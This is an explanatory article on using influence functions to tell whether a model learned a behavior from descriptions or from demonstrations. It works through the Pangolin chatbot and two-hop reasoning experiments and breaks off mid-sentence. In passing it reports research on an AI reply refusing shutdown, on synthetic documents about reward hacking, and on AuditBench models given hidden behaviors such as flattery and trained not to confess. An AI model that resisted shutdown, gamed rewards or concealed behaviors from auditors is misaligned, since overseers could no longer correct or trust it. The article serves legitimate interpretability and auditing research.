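# Separating documents that describe a behavior from documents that demonstrate it

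## Descriptions, demonstrations and influence scores

A language model can learn a behavior from text that describes it or text that demonstrates it. For a chatbot that replies to everyone in German, one training document might consist only of the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German." Another might be a chat in which a user asks about the weather in English and the assistant replies in German. Training on either could make a model more likely to reply in German later.

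Training data attribution methods score training documents by their contribution to a model's output. Influence functions, among the most widely studied of these methods, use gradients to estimate how an output would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. Researchers do not yet know whether such scores can show if a behavior came from descriptions or demonstrations. A developer who wants to remove a behavior needs to know which documents to delete, and filtering out bad chats does little good if the model learned the behavior from articles about bad chats. No published study seems to have trained matched models on descriptions and on demonstrations of the same behavior and then compared their influence scores, so the evidence is fragmentary.

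### Telling and showing

A demonstration is a training document that contains an instance of a behavior, and a description is one that states what someone or something does without containing an instance of it. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) uses the same two words for the two parts of a fine-tuning set. Its demonstrations include chats in which an assistant turns down requests for medical advice, and its descriptions include statements that questions about a certain body part should be answered. Such a statement is a rule rather than a report, but it counts as a description because it contains no instance of the behavior. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the source of the Pangolin sentence, instead uses the terms declarative information (the stated fact) and procedural knowledge (being able to act on it).

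Clean examples exist mainly because researchers create them deliberately. For instance, a team at Anthropic generated synthetic documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward while violating the intent of a request.

Ordinary text can mix descriptions and demonstrations in one passage. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to its own shutdown. The most influential document for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was a scene from a novel in which a crew is about to leave behind Hal, their ship's computer. In its own dialogue, Hal regrets that a crew member cannot stay and asks for the reasons, which is more or less an instance of an AI pleading. A narrator tells the rest,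 and one character reflects that Hal must be lonely, which is a statement about an AI. The passage gets a single influence score even though it contains both kinds of text.

It is debatable whether Hal's lines count as the behavior. Grosse and colleagues describe Hal as pleading with the crew to stay. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse remarked that Hal is not trying to prevent a shutdown in that scene and only expresses humanlike motivations such as loneliness. The second-ranked scene, about a man close to death in a desert, has no AI in it, so it demonstrates wanting to live but not an AI refusing shutdown. The label therefore depends on how narrowly a researcher defines the behavior, which they have to decide before sorting any documents.

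Developers now deliberately train models on mixed documents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about its constitution for Claude both improved alignment.

### From text to behavior

A model gets most of its training text during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast corpus. That corpus contains both descriptions and demonstrations of nearly everything. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of selected text, often chats in which the assistant behaves as its developer wants.

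Between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the models' intended behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. A researcher who scored only the fine-tuning chats would miss the documents that caused the difference.

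A model can learn from a demonstration just by imitating it, but to learn from a description it must turn a fact about a behavior into the behavior. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that are absent from the prompt, without writing out the reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that must immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model presumably combines two stored facts to reach Camilo José Cela. The German chatbot requires similar reasoning when the prompt mentions only the company, Latent AI. The model must combine the fact that Latent AI makes Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German, and then write in German. Berglund and colleagues got some models to do this without ever showing them a Pangolin reply.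 Evans adds that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned or memorized the response. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer or earlier, during training.

Under Berglund and colleagues' definition, a model reasons out of context when a document influences its output and the link between document and prompt takes real understanding to see. Influence here is counterfactual, meaning that the model would have answered differently without that document or any other with the same information. The condition about other documents matters a lot when a training set contains one fact in hundreds of wordings.

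### The influence function, step by step

The idea behind influence scores comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes it as a counterfactual question about how the trained parameters, and therefore the outputs, would change if a copy of a training example were added to the dataset. Retraining the model once per document would answer this directly, but it would take too much compute.

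An influence function estimates the effect of the retraining without running it. The document is given an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, where $\epsilon = 0$ corresponds to the original model. As $\epsilon$ grows, the best parameters move along a curve. The influence function takes the slope of that curve at zero and extrapolates linearly to the weight of one extra copy of the document. The calculation multiplies a gradient for the query, a matrix, and a gradient for the document, in that order.

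The query consists of a prompt and the completion whose probability we want to explain. For the chatbot, the prompt is the weather question and the completion is the German reply. The quantity of interest is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p; \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $z_p$ is the prompt and $z_c$ is the completion. Its gradient has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the log-probability would rise if that parameter increased.

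The document's gradient is computed the same way, but from the document's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document's text. Training moves the parameters against this gradient to reduce the loss.

Training on the German chat improves the prediction of German words after an English question, which is almost exactly what the query measures. Training on the Pangolin sentence instead improves the prediction of the English word "German." A single demonstration should therefore score higher than a single description, unless the model's internal representations link the English word to the habit of writing German. Wording affects scores even among plain statements of fact. Grosse and colleagues found that scores drop sharply when the key phrases swap places.

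The matrix between the gradients is the inverse of the curvature, which describes how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move from their current values. Suppose a document's gradient is 1 for each of two parameters, and the curvature is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Dividing by the curvature gives a shift of 0.1 in the first parameter and 10 in the second. A shift of 10 is not small, so researchers add a constant called damping to the curvature. With damping of 0.1, the second parameter shifts by 5 and the first shifts about as far as before.

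Put together, the score that Grosse and colleagues compute is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^s)^\top \,(\mathbf{G} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^s)$$

where:

- $\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)$ is the influence of the training document $z_m$ on the quantity $f$
- $\theta^s$ is the set of final trained parameters
- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^s)$ is the gradient of the query, and the $\top$ turns it on its side so that the whole product comes out as one number
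- $\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a stand-in for the true curvature of the training loss
- $\lambda$ is the damping and $\mathbf{I}$ the identity matrix
- $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^s)$ is the gradient of the document's loss.

The score has a minus sign because the query is measured by log-probability, which should go up, and the document by loss, which should go down. A positive score means adding the document makes the completion more likely. Some papers drop the sign. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures the query by loss too, so the two minus signs cancel.

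On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of the document multiplies the probability of the whole completion by $e$, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions they plotted.

Grosse and colleagues tried comparing the two gradients directly, without the curvature. This comparison tracked their reference values less well, and the documents it ranked highest for an 810-million-parameter model had no noticeable relationship to the query.

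$\mathbf{G}$ has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a large model it is too big to invert exactly. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the inverse. It treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, it approximates the matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller ones, one summarizing the layer's inputs and the other summarizing the gradients at its outputs. It then keeps the eigenvectors of this product but re-estimates the curvature along each. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each of these curvature values, and applying the inverse divides by the sums. Researchers fit the approximation once per model and reuse it for every query. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold the majority of a transformer's parameters.

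Each candidate document's gradient must still be computed, and doing this for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments. They also tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap with the query, but warned that this biases the results considerably. Such a filter would favor a German chat, which shares many words with a German reply, and could discard the Pangolin sentence, which shares none, before anyone computed its score.

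The formula can also divide a document's score among its tokens, so one could compare the total for Hal's lines with the total for the narrator's. This would solve the problem only partly, at best, because the gradient at any one token carries information from the rest of the sequence. Grosse and colleagues caution that a token with a large share is not necessarily the one whose removal would matter most.

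### What the score approximates

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that an influence score takes little compute to calculate and approximates the effect of removing one document and retraining, if the training loss has a single lowest point and the model is exactly at it. Neural networks meet neither condition, because many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before the model reaches any of them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

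The usual repair comes from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which changed the target. Its proximal Bregman response function starts from the finished model and looks for the parameters that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

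Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on example $x_i$, and $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old. The sum penalizes these changes across the training data. The $\epsilon$ term favors predicting the document better, and the $\lambda$ term penalizes moving the parameters. The influence formula gives the first-order solution, and its damping is the $\lambda$ penalty, not just a numerical fix.

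An influence score estimates a small, local change around the final weights and does not replay the training run. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss nonlinear developments such as the formation of complex circuits. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, but left open how well that response captures real training. This could matter particularly for descriptions. If training early on a statement that Pangolin answers in German changed how a model learned from later chats, the formula would have no term for that history.

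A retraining test, in which researchers train again with some documents added or removed, does include the history. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that the measured effect of removing one document is highly sensitive to randomness between training runs, so the test is also an imperfect measure for single documents. Removing groups of documents should give a stronger signal.

Many researchers also rescale the scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides each score by the size of the document's gradient, which keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the query's gradient too, so their score measures only how closely the two gradients match in direction. They suspect that this raises the rank of very short sentences that only mention the right name. Descriptions are often one sentence long and demonstrations a whole chat, so the choice between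 raw and rescaled scores could by itself favor one kind of document in a ranking. Rescaled scores also no longer estimate a change in log-probability, and adding them up does not give the estimated effect of a group of documents.

### What "separating" can mean

Talk of separating descriptions from demonstrations can refer to labeling, measuring or inferring. An influence method faces a test only in measuring and inferring.

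*Labeling* means reading a document and deciding whether it describes or demonstrates a behavior. A researcher runs an influence search, reads the top twenty results and marks each one. This is useful and, except for Hal, not very hard, but it relies on the reader to separate the documents. Often even labeling is unnecessary. Grosse and colleagues attribute role-playing to "examples or descriptions of similar behaviors" without separating the two, which was fine because they wanted to know whether the model was imitating its training data or planning.

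*Measuring* means finding how much of the behavior each kind of text caused, after the texts have been labeled. A retraining test measures this directly. Meinke and Evans, for example, fine-tuned one model on demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus descriptions, then compared the models' answers. An influence method estimates the effect with less compute by summing the scores in each group, and the estimate is good if the sums agree with the retraining results.

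*Inferring* means working out the source of a behavior from the pattern of scores alone, with the labels hidden. Behaviors learned from descriptions might show many low scores, while those learned from demonstrations show a few high ones. Testing this would require models built so that the source of the behavior is known, and other explanations would have to be ruled out. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a high score may come from some other feature that the document shares with the query. For example, a chat shares its layout with any query that is also a chat, so a pattern that seems to mark demonstrations might only mark chats.

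### Ranks and totals

It is easy to make an arithmetic mistake when measuring influence, as an example shows. Suppose a training set holds 24 demonstrations and 200 descriptions of the German habit. The sizes are based on Meinke and Evans, who trained on 24 demonstrations and had 200 phrasings of each description, but the scores are made up.

| Kind of document | Number | Score of each | Sum | Share of total |
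|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 24 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Descriptions | 200 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 62.5% |

The descriptions account for 62.5% of the summed influence, but the top 24 documents are all demonstrations, so anyone who looked only at those would conclude that the model learned its German from chats. Which kind has the larger total depends on how many documents are included. In the top 100, the 24 demonstrations lead the 76 descriptions by 1.2 to 0.76. The totals are equal at rank 144, and the descriptions lead from rank 145 on. One chat has five times the influence of one descriptive sentence, but the sentences have more influence in total, so which kind matters more per document and which matters more overall are separate questions.

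Measured influence scores allow for this. In the 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, so the remaining 99% accounted for at least 48%. They acknowledge that this measure is crude because it ignores negative scores. A list of the top twenty out of 10 million sequences covers only 0.0002% of them. Sindlinger and colleagues found a gap between totals and ranks in a controlled setting. Documents with the target property stood out from the rest on average in most comparisons, but their share of the top ten ranged from 86% for one grammatical pattern to 30% for another.

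Influence scores can be added within the formula because the same inverse curvature applies to every document's gradient. Whether the sum matches the actual effect of removing those documents and retraining has to be tested. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using simple classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, then removed each group and retrained. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The sums mostly underestimated the actual effects, and Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples showing that neither the correlation nor the underestimation need hold in general.

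Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that summing influence scores can overstate a group's effect. Two near-duplicate documents each look highly influential, but adding both does about as much as adding one. The two results are consistent because deleting documents differs from adding them. Suppose a model was trained on 200 paraphrases of the Pangolin sentence. Deleting one leaves 199 that still state the fact, so each paraphrase gets a low score. Deleting all 200 removes the fact, and the effect is larger than the sum of those scores. When paraphrases are instead added to the training data of a model that has seen none, the first few produce most of the benefit, so the total is smaller than the early scores would suggest.

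In the invented example, deleting all 200 descriptions would therefore probably reduce the German habit by more than the predicted 2.0, and adding another 200 would raise it by less, because paraphrased descriptions are near-duplicates. If the 24 chats differ more among themselves, the sum of their scores should be more accurate, and the 62.5% would then be off by an amount that only a retraining test could determine. Most of the direct checks on group sums also come from small classifiers, and language models may behave differently.

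A sum near zero may also reflect either uniformly weak documents or strong ones that cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Groups Don't Move as One*. For example, 100 documents might state that Pangolin answers in German, each scoring 0.02, and another 100 that it answers in French, each scoring −0.02. The total for descriptions would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at totals would dismiss the descriptions as irrelevant. Choi and colleagues suggest also reporting the spread, measured as half the variance of the scores within the group. In their experiments, also on small models, the sum tended to be less accurate where that spread was larger.

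## Chatbots that acted on descriptions alone

The Pangolin sentence is one of the descriptions that Berglund and colleagues wrote in 2023 for seven invented chatbots. Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest." Of the other three, one picks a name out of the input, one judges the input's sentiment, and one answers incorrectly. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model that had only read about a chatbot could behave like it.

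The models were base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Each test prompt contained the chatbot's name and an input, and ended where the reply should begin. It did not mention the task, so the model had to rely on its fine-tuning data. The test had 100 questions for each of the seven chatbots, and the overall score is the average across chatbots. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 2% before fine-tuning.

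Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned models on one sentence per chatbot, repeated in 300 identical copies. The best score was 6%, which they attributed to noise in the automatic grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT reword each sentence in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the task. Trained on these documents and no demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model scored 17%. The researchers did not settle why rewording helps. Perhaps a model can memorize a repeated sentence as a string, but learning the fact behind it makes 300 different wordings easier to predict.

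### Which runs contained demonstrations

The 17% run used descriptions alone, but most of the published scores, including the comparison of model sizes, come from a larger default dataset that also contains demonstrations. Its 3,150 documents consist of 300 reworded descriptions for each of ten chatbots and 50 demonstrations for each of three. Those three are extra chatbots that never appear in the tests, included so that the model can learn that a description predicts what a chatbot does.

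No run contained a demonstration of a tested chatbot. Every row except the last used the largest GPT-3 model. The runs differed as follows.

| Fine-tuning set | Demonstrations of other chatbots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per chatbot, repeated | None | 6% at most |
| Reworded descriptions | None | 17% |
| Repeated sentences plus demonstrations | Yes | No better than before fine-tuning |
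| Reworded descriptions plus demonstrations (default) | 50 for each of three | 37% |
| Default set plus documents giving each chatbot an alias | 100 for each of three | 9% (LLaMA-1, 13 billion parameters) |

One of the three extra chatbots answers in French. In its demonstrations, the assistant first writes out a thought that it must respond in French because of which chatbot it is, and then does so. The default run therefore shows a chatbot answering an English question in a foreign language because it is described as doing so. This is about as close as a training set can come to demonstrating Pangolin without including any German. The model still had to get the link between the name Pangolin and German from the descriptions, but the higher score in this run suggests that demonstrations of other chatbots helped it act on such links.

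Even the 17% run excluded demonstrations only from the fine-tuning data. GPT-3's pretraining data included plenty of German, so a description only had to connect an invented name to something the model could already do. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining.

In the default run with the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored zero on German and on answering incorrectly, and about 10% each on sentiment and names. Its average came mostly from calling codes (60%), antonyms (70%) and Quokka's fixed phrase (100%). The Quokka result is somewhat suspect because the description contains the exact sentence the chatbot is supposed to say, so a model could succeed by repeating memorized text. The four GPT-3 models averaged 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Without Quokka, the two largest would average roughly 18% and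 25%, and the two smallest almost nothing.

Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked about a chatbot in a new way. They were much worse at acting on them, partly because small models are bad at these tasks even with the instruction in the prompt. Anyone computing influence scores would therefore have to choose the query carefully, because in a small model a description could have a large influence on the answer to "What does Pangolin do?" and almost none on the reply to a question about the weather.

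### Deleting the descriptions

Berglund and colleagues also ran what amounts to a retraining test on a group of descriptions. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two versions of the dataset, one complete and one without the Pangolin descriptions. Both versions included demonstrations of two other chatbots but none of Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both models to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German, though the prompt never mentioned German.

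After 500 training steps, the model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. The other model never found the bonus. With 50 runs for each version, this is good evidence that the descriptions caused the difference.

The final habit came from both descriptions and demonstrations, though. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for its own German replies, so by the end it had learned from many demonstrations it had written itself. It also answered in German somewhat more often when the prompt named a different chatbot. An influence score computed on the final weights might attribute the habit almost entirely to the model's own replies, because the descriptions mattered mainly at the start and the formula does not replay the training run. This is an inference, and Berglund and colleagues did not compute influence scores.

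What they call demonstrations in their experiment on source reliability are really descriptions. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning set also included descriptions with no source attached. These agreed with TechNews a fixed share of the time. The largest GPT-3 then had to say what the other 20 chatbots do.

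When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time at 90% agreement, 92% at 75%, and 60% at 50%, where neither source was more reliable. The effect of a description therefore depended on whether other documents had supported its source, which can't be determined from the description alone. But the test measured recall and never required the model to act as the chatbot. Early attempts to combine source reliability with the behavior test were inconclusive. The conflict was also between two descriptions, whereas Meinke and Evans set up a conflict between descriptions and demonstrations.

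### Instructions worth a hundred examples

Later work supports the idea that demonstrations of other behaviors help a model use descriptions. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with randomly generated Python programs that turn one whole number into another. A program's source code is its description, and a worked example with a particular input is a demonstration. The programs were new to the models, so the experiment partly meets the tougher test.

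The model was trained first on the code and worked examples of 100 programs, then on only the code of 100 new programs. After both stages, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B could run the new programs with 37% accuracy when the prompt identified them without showing their code. Either stage alone produced little or no ability to do this. After the first stage, training on one program's code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it.

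As Cook and colleagues note, that exchange rate doesn't count what the first stage required. The first stage also makes it harder to say where the behavior came from. The training data contains no examples of the new program, so the model learned it from a description in the sense used here, but it could not have used that description without demonstrations of other programs. A developer could largely prevent the behavior by deleting either the new program's code or the entire first stage.

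Cook and colleagues also found that models generalize differently from code than from examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented ciphers, which encode a message by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When most of the examples used a few shifts, the model trained on them did worse on the others. A model trained on the code was more consistent across shifts, and one trained on both did best. The pattern of a model's errors might therefore help show whether it learned a behavior from a description or from examples, at least when the examples covered some cases much more than others.

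### Traces of the two routes

If descriptions and demonstrations changed a model's weights in different ways, a researcher could perhaps tell afterwards which had produced a behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, came close to the comparison this would need. They used two methods to give Llama 3.3 70B each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a bias toward Russian interests, and both worked. For each behavior, one version of the model learned from 40,000 documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behavior in an invented AI system called PRISM-4. The other learned from 3,000 chats that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

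The document-trained models frequently confessed to the behavior when asked, but most of the chat-trained ones did not do so reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess and had an AI agent try to identify the hidden behaviors. The document-trained models were still easier to audit.

Part of that difference may reflect the format of the training text. The best tool let the agent see how a model continues raw text outside any chat. With it, the agent found the behavior in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models that had received the milder of the two kinds of training against confession. Those models had trained on raw documents, so one would expect their continuations of raw text to reveal the behavior. In one case, a tool exposed a chat-trained model's training data by making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model's hidden behavior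 was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic.

The audited models are also not a clean comparison, because the training against confession included 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior for both kinds of model. Some of the documents may also mix description and demonstration, since a report of an evaluation can easily quote a reply. None of the auditing tools scored training documents.

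### One direction in the activations

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a more direct account of what fine-tuning changes. They argue that in many cases it mostly adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Researchers call this a steering vector because adding it pushes the model toward a general concept such as caution.

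In their main tasks, they reversed the Pangolin setup by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on instances and testing whether it could state what the instances had in common. In one task, the model always chose the safer of two options and then had to say whether it was cautious. In others, it trained on distances from an unnamed city, or on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and had to identify the city or function. None of the tasks used descriptions of a behavior as training data.

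Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They recorded the vector that the add-on contributed at each of the last 20 tokens of two passages, one from the training data and one about the Battle of Trafalgar. In every task they compared this way, almost all the vectors lay along the same line, so the add-on was doing much the same thing on the Trafalgar passage as on the training text.

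That could still have been a side effect, so Wang and colleagues extracted the shared direction and added it to the original model without the LoRA add-on. This also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. They then trained a single vector from scratch for each task, which worked as well as the add-ons or better. For the cautious model, the words closest to the extracted direction included "cautious," "lowering," and words for reducing in several other languages.

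The account has gaps. It rests largely on experiments with add-ons to a single layer, and when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning to explain on two of the tasks. In a fourth task, the model was trained to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned to do this but could not report having such a trigger, whether trained with LoRA or with a vector, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a vector is enough.

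What would this mean for influence scores? Suppose that the Pangolin sentence and a German reply from Pangolin both push the model to add the same direction $u$ whenever the name appears. This is an inference, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. If we look only at movement along $u$, the influence formula reduces to

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m) \approx \frac{a_q \, a_m}{c + \lambda}$$

where $a_q$ is how fast the query's log-probability rises along $u$, $a_m$ is how fast the document's own log-probability rises, $c$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping. Only $a_m$ varies from document to document. A description with $a_m = 0.2$ would get exactly the same score as a demonstration with $a_m = 0.2$. Such scores would rank documents by strength and could not separate them by kind.

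A real gradient has many other components, so the two documents' full scores would probably still differ. But the difference could come from German words or chat layout, the kind of shared feature that Sindlinger and colleagues warn about.

This is hard to check by comparing trained vectors, because Wang and colleagues repeated training on the same function with different random seeds and got vectors that had little similarity to one another. A difference between a description-trained vector and a demonstration-trained one would therefore mean little by itself. Researchers would have to train several of each and check whether vectors are more similar within each kind than across the two. For influence scores, it would be more direct to compare the gradients of both kinds of document at one fixed set of weights.

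### Descriptions first, demonstrations after

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of chatbots before showing the models demonstrations. They reused Pangolin and Albatross (the chatbot that answers incorrectly) and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The models trained on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, none of which contained an example of the chatbot's behavior.

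The first experiment put the demonstrations in the prompt, as a conversation in which the model appeared to have already replied in a chatbot's style. The model then had to give its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It failed to identify the other two chatbots from their replies, and seeing replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

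In the second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the demonstrations in seven rounds of 50 replies each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and the share rose with each round until it passed 90%. A control model went through the same rounds without having read the descriptions.

After four rounds, half the words in the first model's own replies began with a vowel. The control needed all seven rounds to reach that level. The descriptions thus seem to have reduced the number of demonstrations needed by 150, and by then the first model had not seen a reply in which more than 70% of the words began with a vowel. GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit.

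Imran and colleagues attribute the difference to the model inferring that it was being trained to act as Axolotl. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often after the first rounds, but the rate fell after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth, even though its replies kept the vowel habit. The researchers suggest the model may have been forgetting the earlier training.

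The control is also weaker than it could be because it was not trained on any descriptions. The other model was, and it had also learned to give short answers of similar length. Imran and colleagues say they do not know how this affected the results. A better control would have been trained on descriptions of chatbots with unrelated habits. Only Axolotl's behavior comes in degrees, so the result is based on a single behavior.

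If the effect is real, it complicates attribution. Both models learned from the same 350 demonstrations, but those demonstrations had a larger effect on the model that had read the descriptions. A researcher who looked only at the fine-tuning replies would find plenty of demonstrations to explain the vowels and would have no reason to look for another cause. Imran and colleagues proposed using influence functions to find which documents matter when a model infers a chatbot's name, but did not do so themselves.

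### Facts that work only in pairs

The last row of the table on Berglund and colleagues' runs is the Latent AI test. The prompt gives only an alias for the chatbot, and no document links that alias to German. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning because the model has to get from the alias to the name, then from the name to the behavior.

The best model averaged only 9%. German was the exception, because with one prompt format GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Berglund and colleagues argue that this cannot be explained without out-of-context reasoning. That seems right, but the models may not have needed two hops. With that prompt, they scored about zero on every other chatbot, which would also happen if they had become more likely to answer any alias in German.

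A larger study the following year, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), strengthened this doubt. The researchers taught models invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born, then asked for the birthplace of a person's spouse. The training set included 450 worked examples of the full inference, and the test used 243 others. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts well and could combine them when allowed to write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

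The models could combine two facts when both appeared in the same training document, or when only one of them was new. After learning an invented person's favorite programming language, for example, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the language's creator, which it knew from pretraining. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%. This may be why the ordinary Pangolin test is easier, since the model has to learn the link from the name to German but already knows how to write German.

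Balesni and colleagues suspected that the failure lies in the middle step. They thought that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in one document and to use it as a starting point in another, and that its two internal representations of "Hay" may not match. Forcing the model to store the facts in the right order across its layers did not help.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the failure in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model could combine two facts if the second had been the second step of another inference in training. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed even after long training. The lower layers found the middle entity, but the upper layers couldn't complete the second step. When a fact appeared alone in training, the lower layers had already retrieved the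 answer, so the upper layers learned only to pass it to the output. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the text through them twice, the model could combine facts of both kinds.

The failure depends on the architecture and on what else is in the training data, so it is not a fixed limit on what language models can do. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a description of Pangolin would affect replies to an alias only if that description was also part of a longer chain in other training text.

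Whenever a model does combine two documents, adding up their scores gives the wrong total. Let $w_1$ be the weight in training of a document that says Latent AI makes Pangolin, and $w_2$ the weight of one that says Pangolin answers in German. Suppose the log-probability of a German reply to the alias rises by $w_1 w_2$, so that it gains 1 with both documents and nothing with either one alone. Starting from a model trained on both, the change is

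$$w_1 w_2 - 1 = (w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 1) + (w_1 - 1)(w_2 - 1)$$

Influence scores estimate the first two terms. Deleting both documents sets both weights to zero, and those terms predict a loss of 2. The third term adds back 1, so the true loss is 1. For a model trained on neither document, the same method gives each document a score of zero and misses the effect of adding both together.

This error is the opposite of the one for paraphrases, where deleting the whole group has a larger effect than the individual scores predict. Berglund and colleagues' two-hop dataset would have both problems, with 200 documents linking each chatbot to its aliases and 300 descriptions of what it does. Deleting one document would change almost nothing. Deleting either group should remove whatever two-hop behavior there is, and deleting the other group as well would then change nothing more. It would make no sense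 to credit the descriptions with half of the behavior, because all of it depends on both groups.

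## Descriptions set against demonstrations in one training set

None of the chatbot experiments included descriptions that contradicted the demonstrations, but many of the descriptions in Meinke and Evans's retraining test did. The descriptions had a small effect, measured directly by comparing models trained with and without them.

### Refusals and advice

The first experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta. The demonstrations were 32 short chats, each about a problem with a different body part or object (16 of each). If the user asked about a body part, such as an infected ear, the assistant refused in a sentence starting with "Sorry." If the user asked about an object, such as a broken chair, the assistant gave advice, starting with "Sure."

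For each run, the researchers picked four body parts and four objects at random and left out their chats, so the model saw 24 demonstrations. The eight missing topics appeared only in descriptions, each in 200 wordings. The descriptions told the model to answer questions about two of the body parts, against the pattern in the chats, and to refuse questions about the other two. The objects had the same split, so a general drift toward giving advice would cancel out. If every topic got all 200 wordings, each model read 1,600 descriptions.

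Models trained only on the demonstrations learned the intended pattern. On topics that did not appear in the chats, they chose correctly between "Sorry" and "Sure" 95% of the time. Their median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

Meinke and Evans measured the change from there with what they call the direction-adjusted effect:

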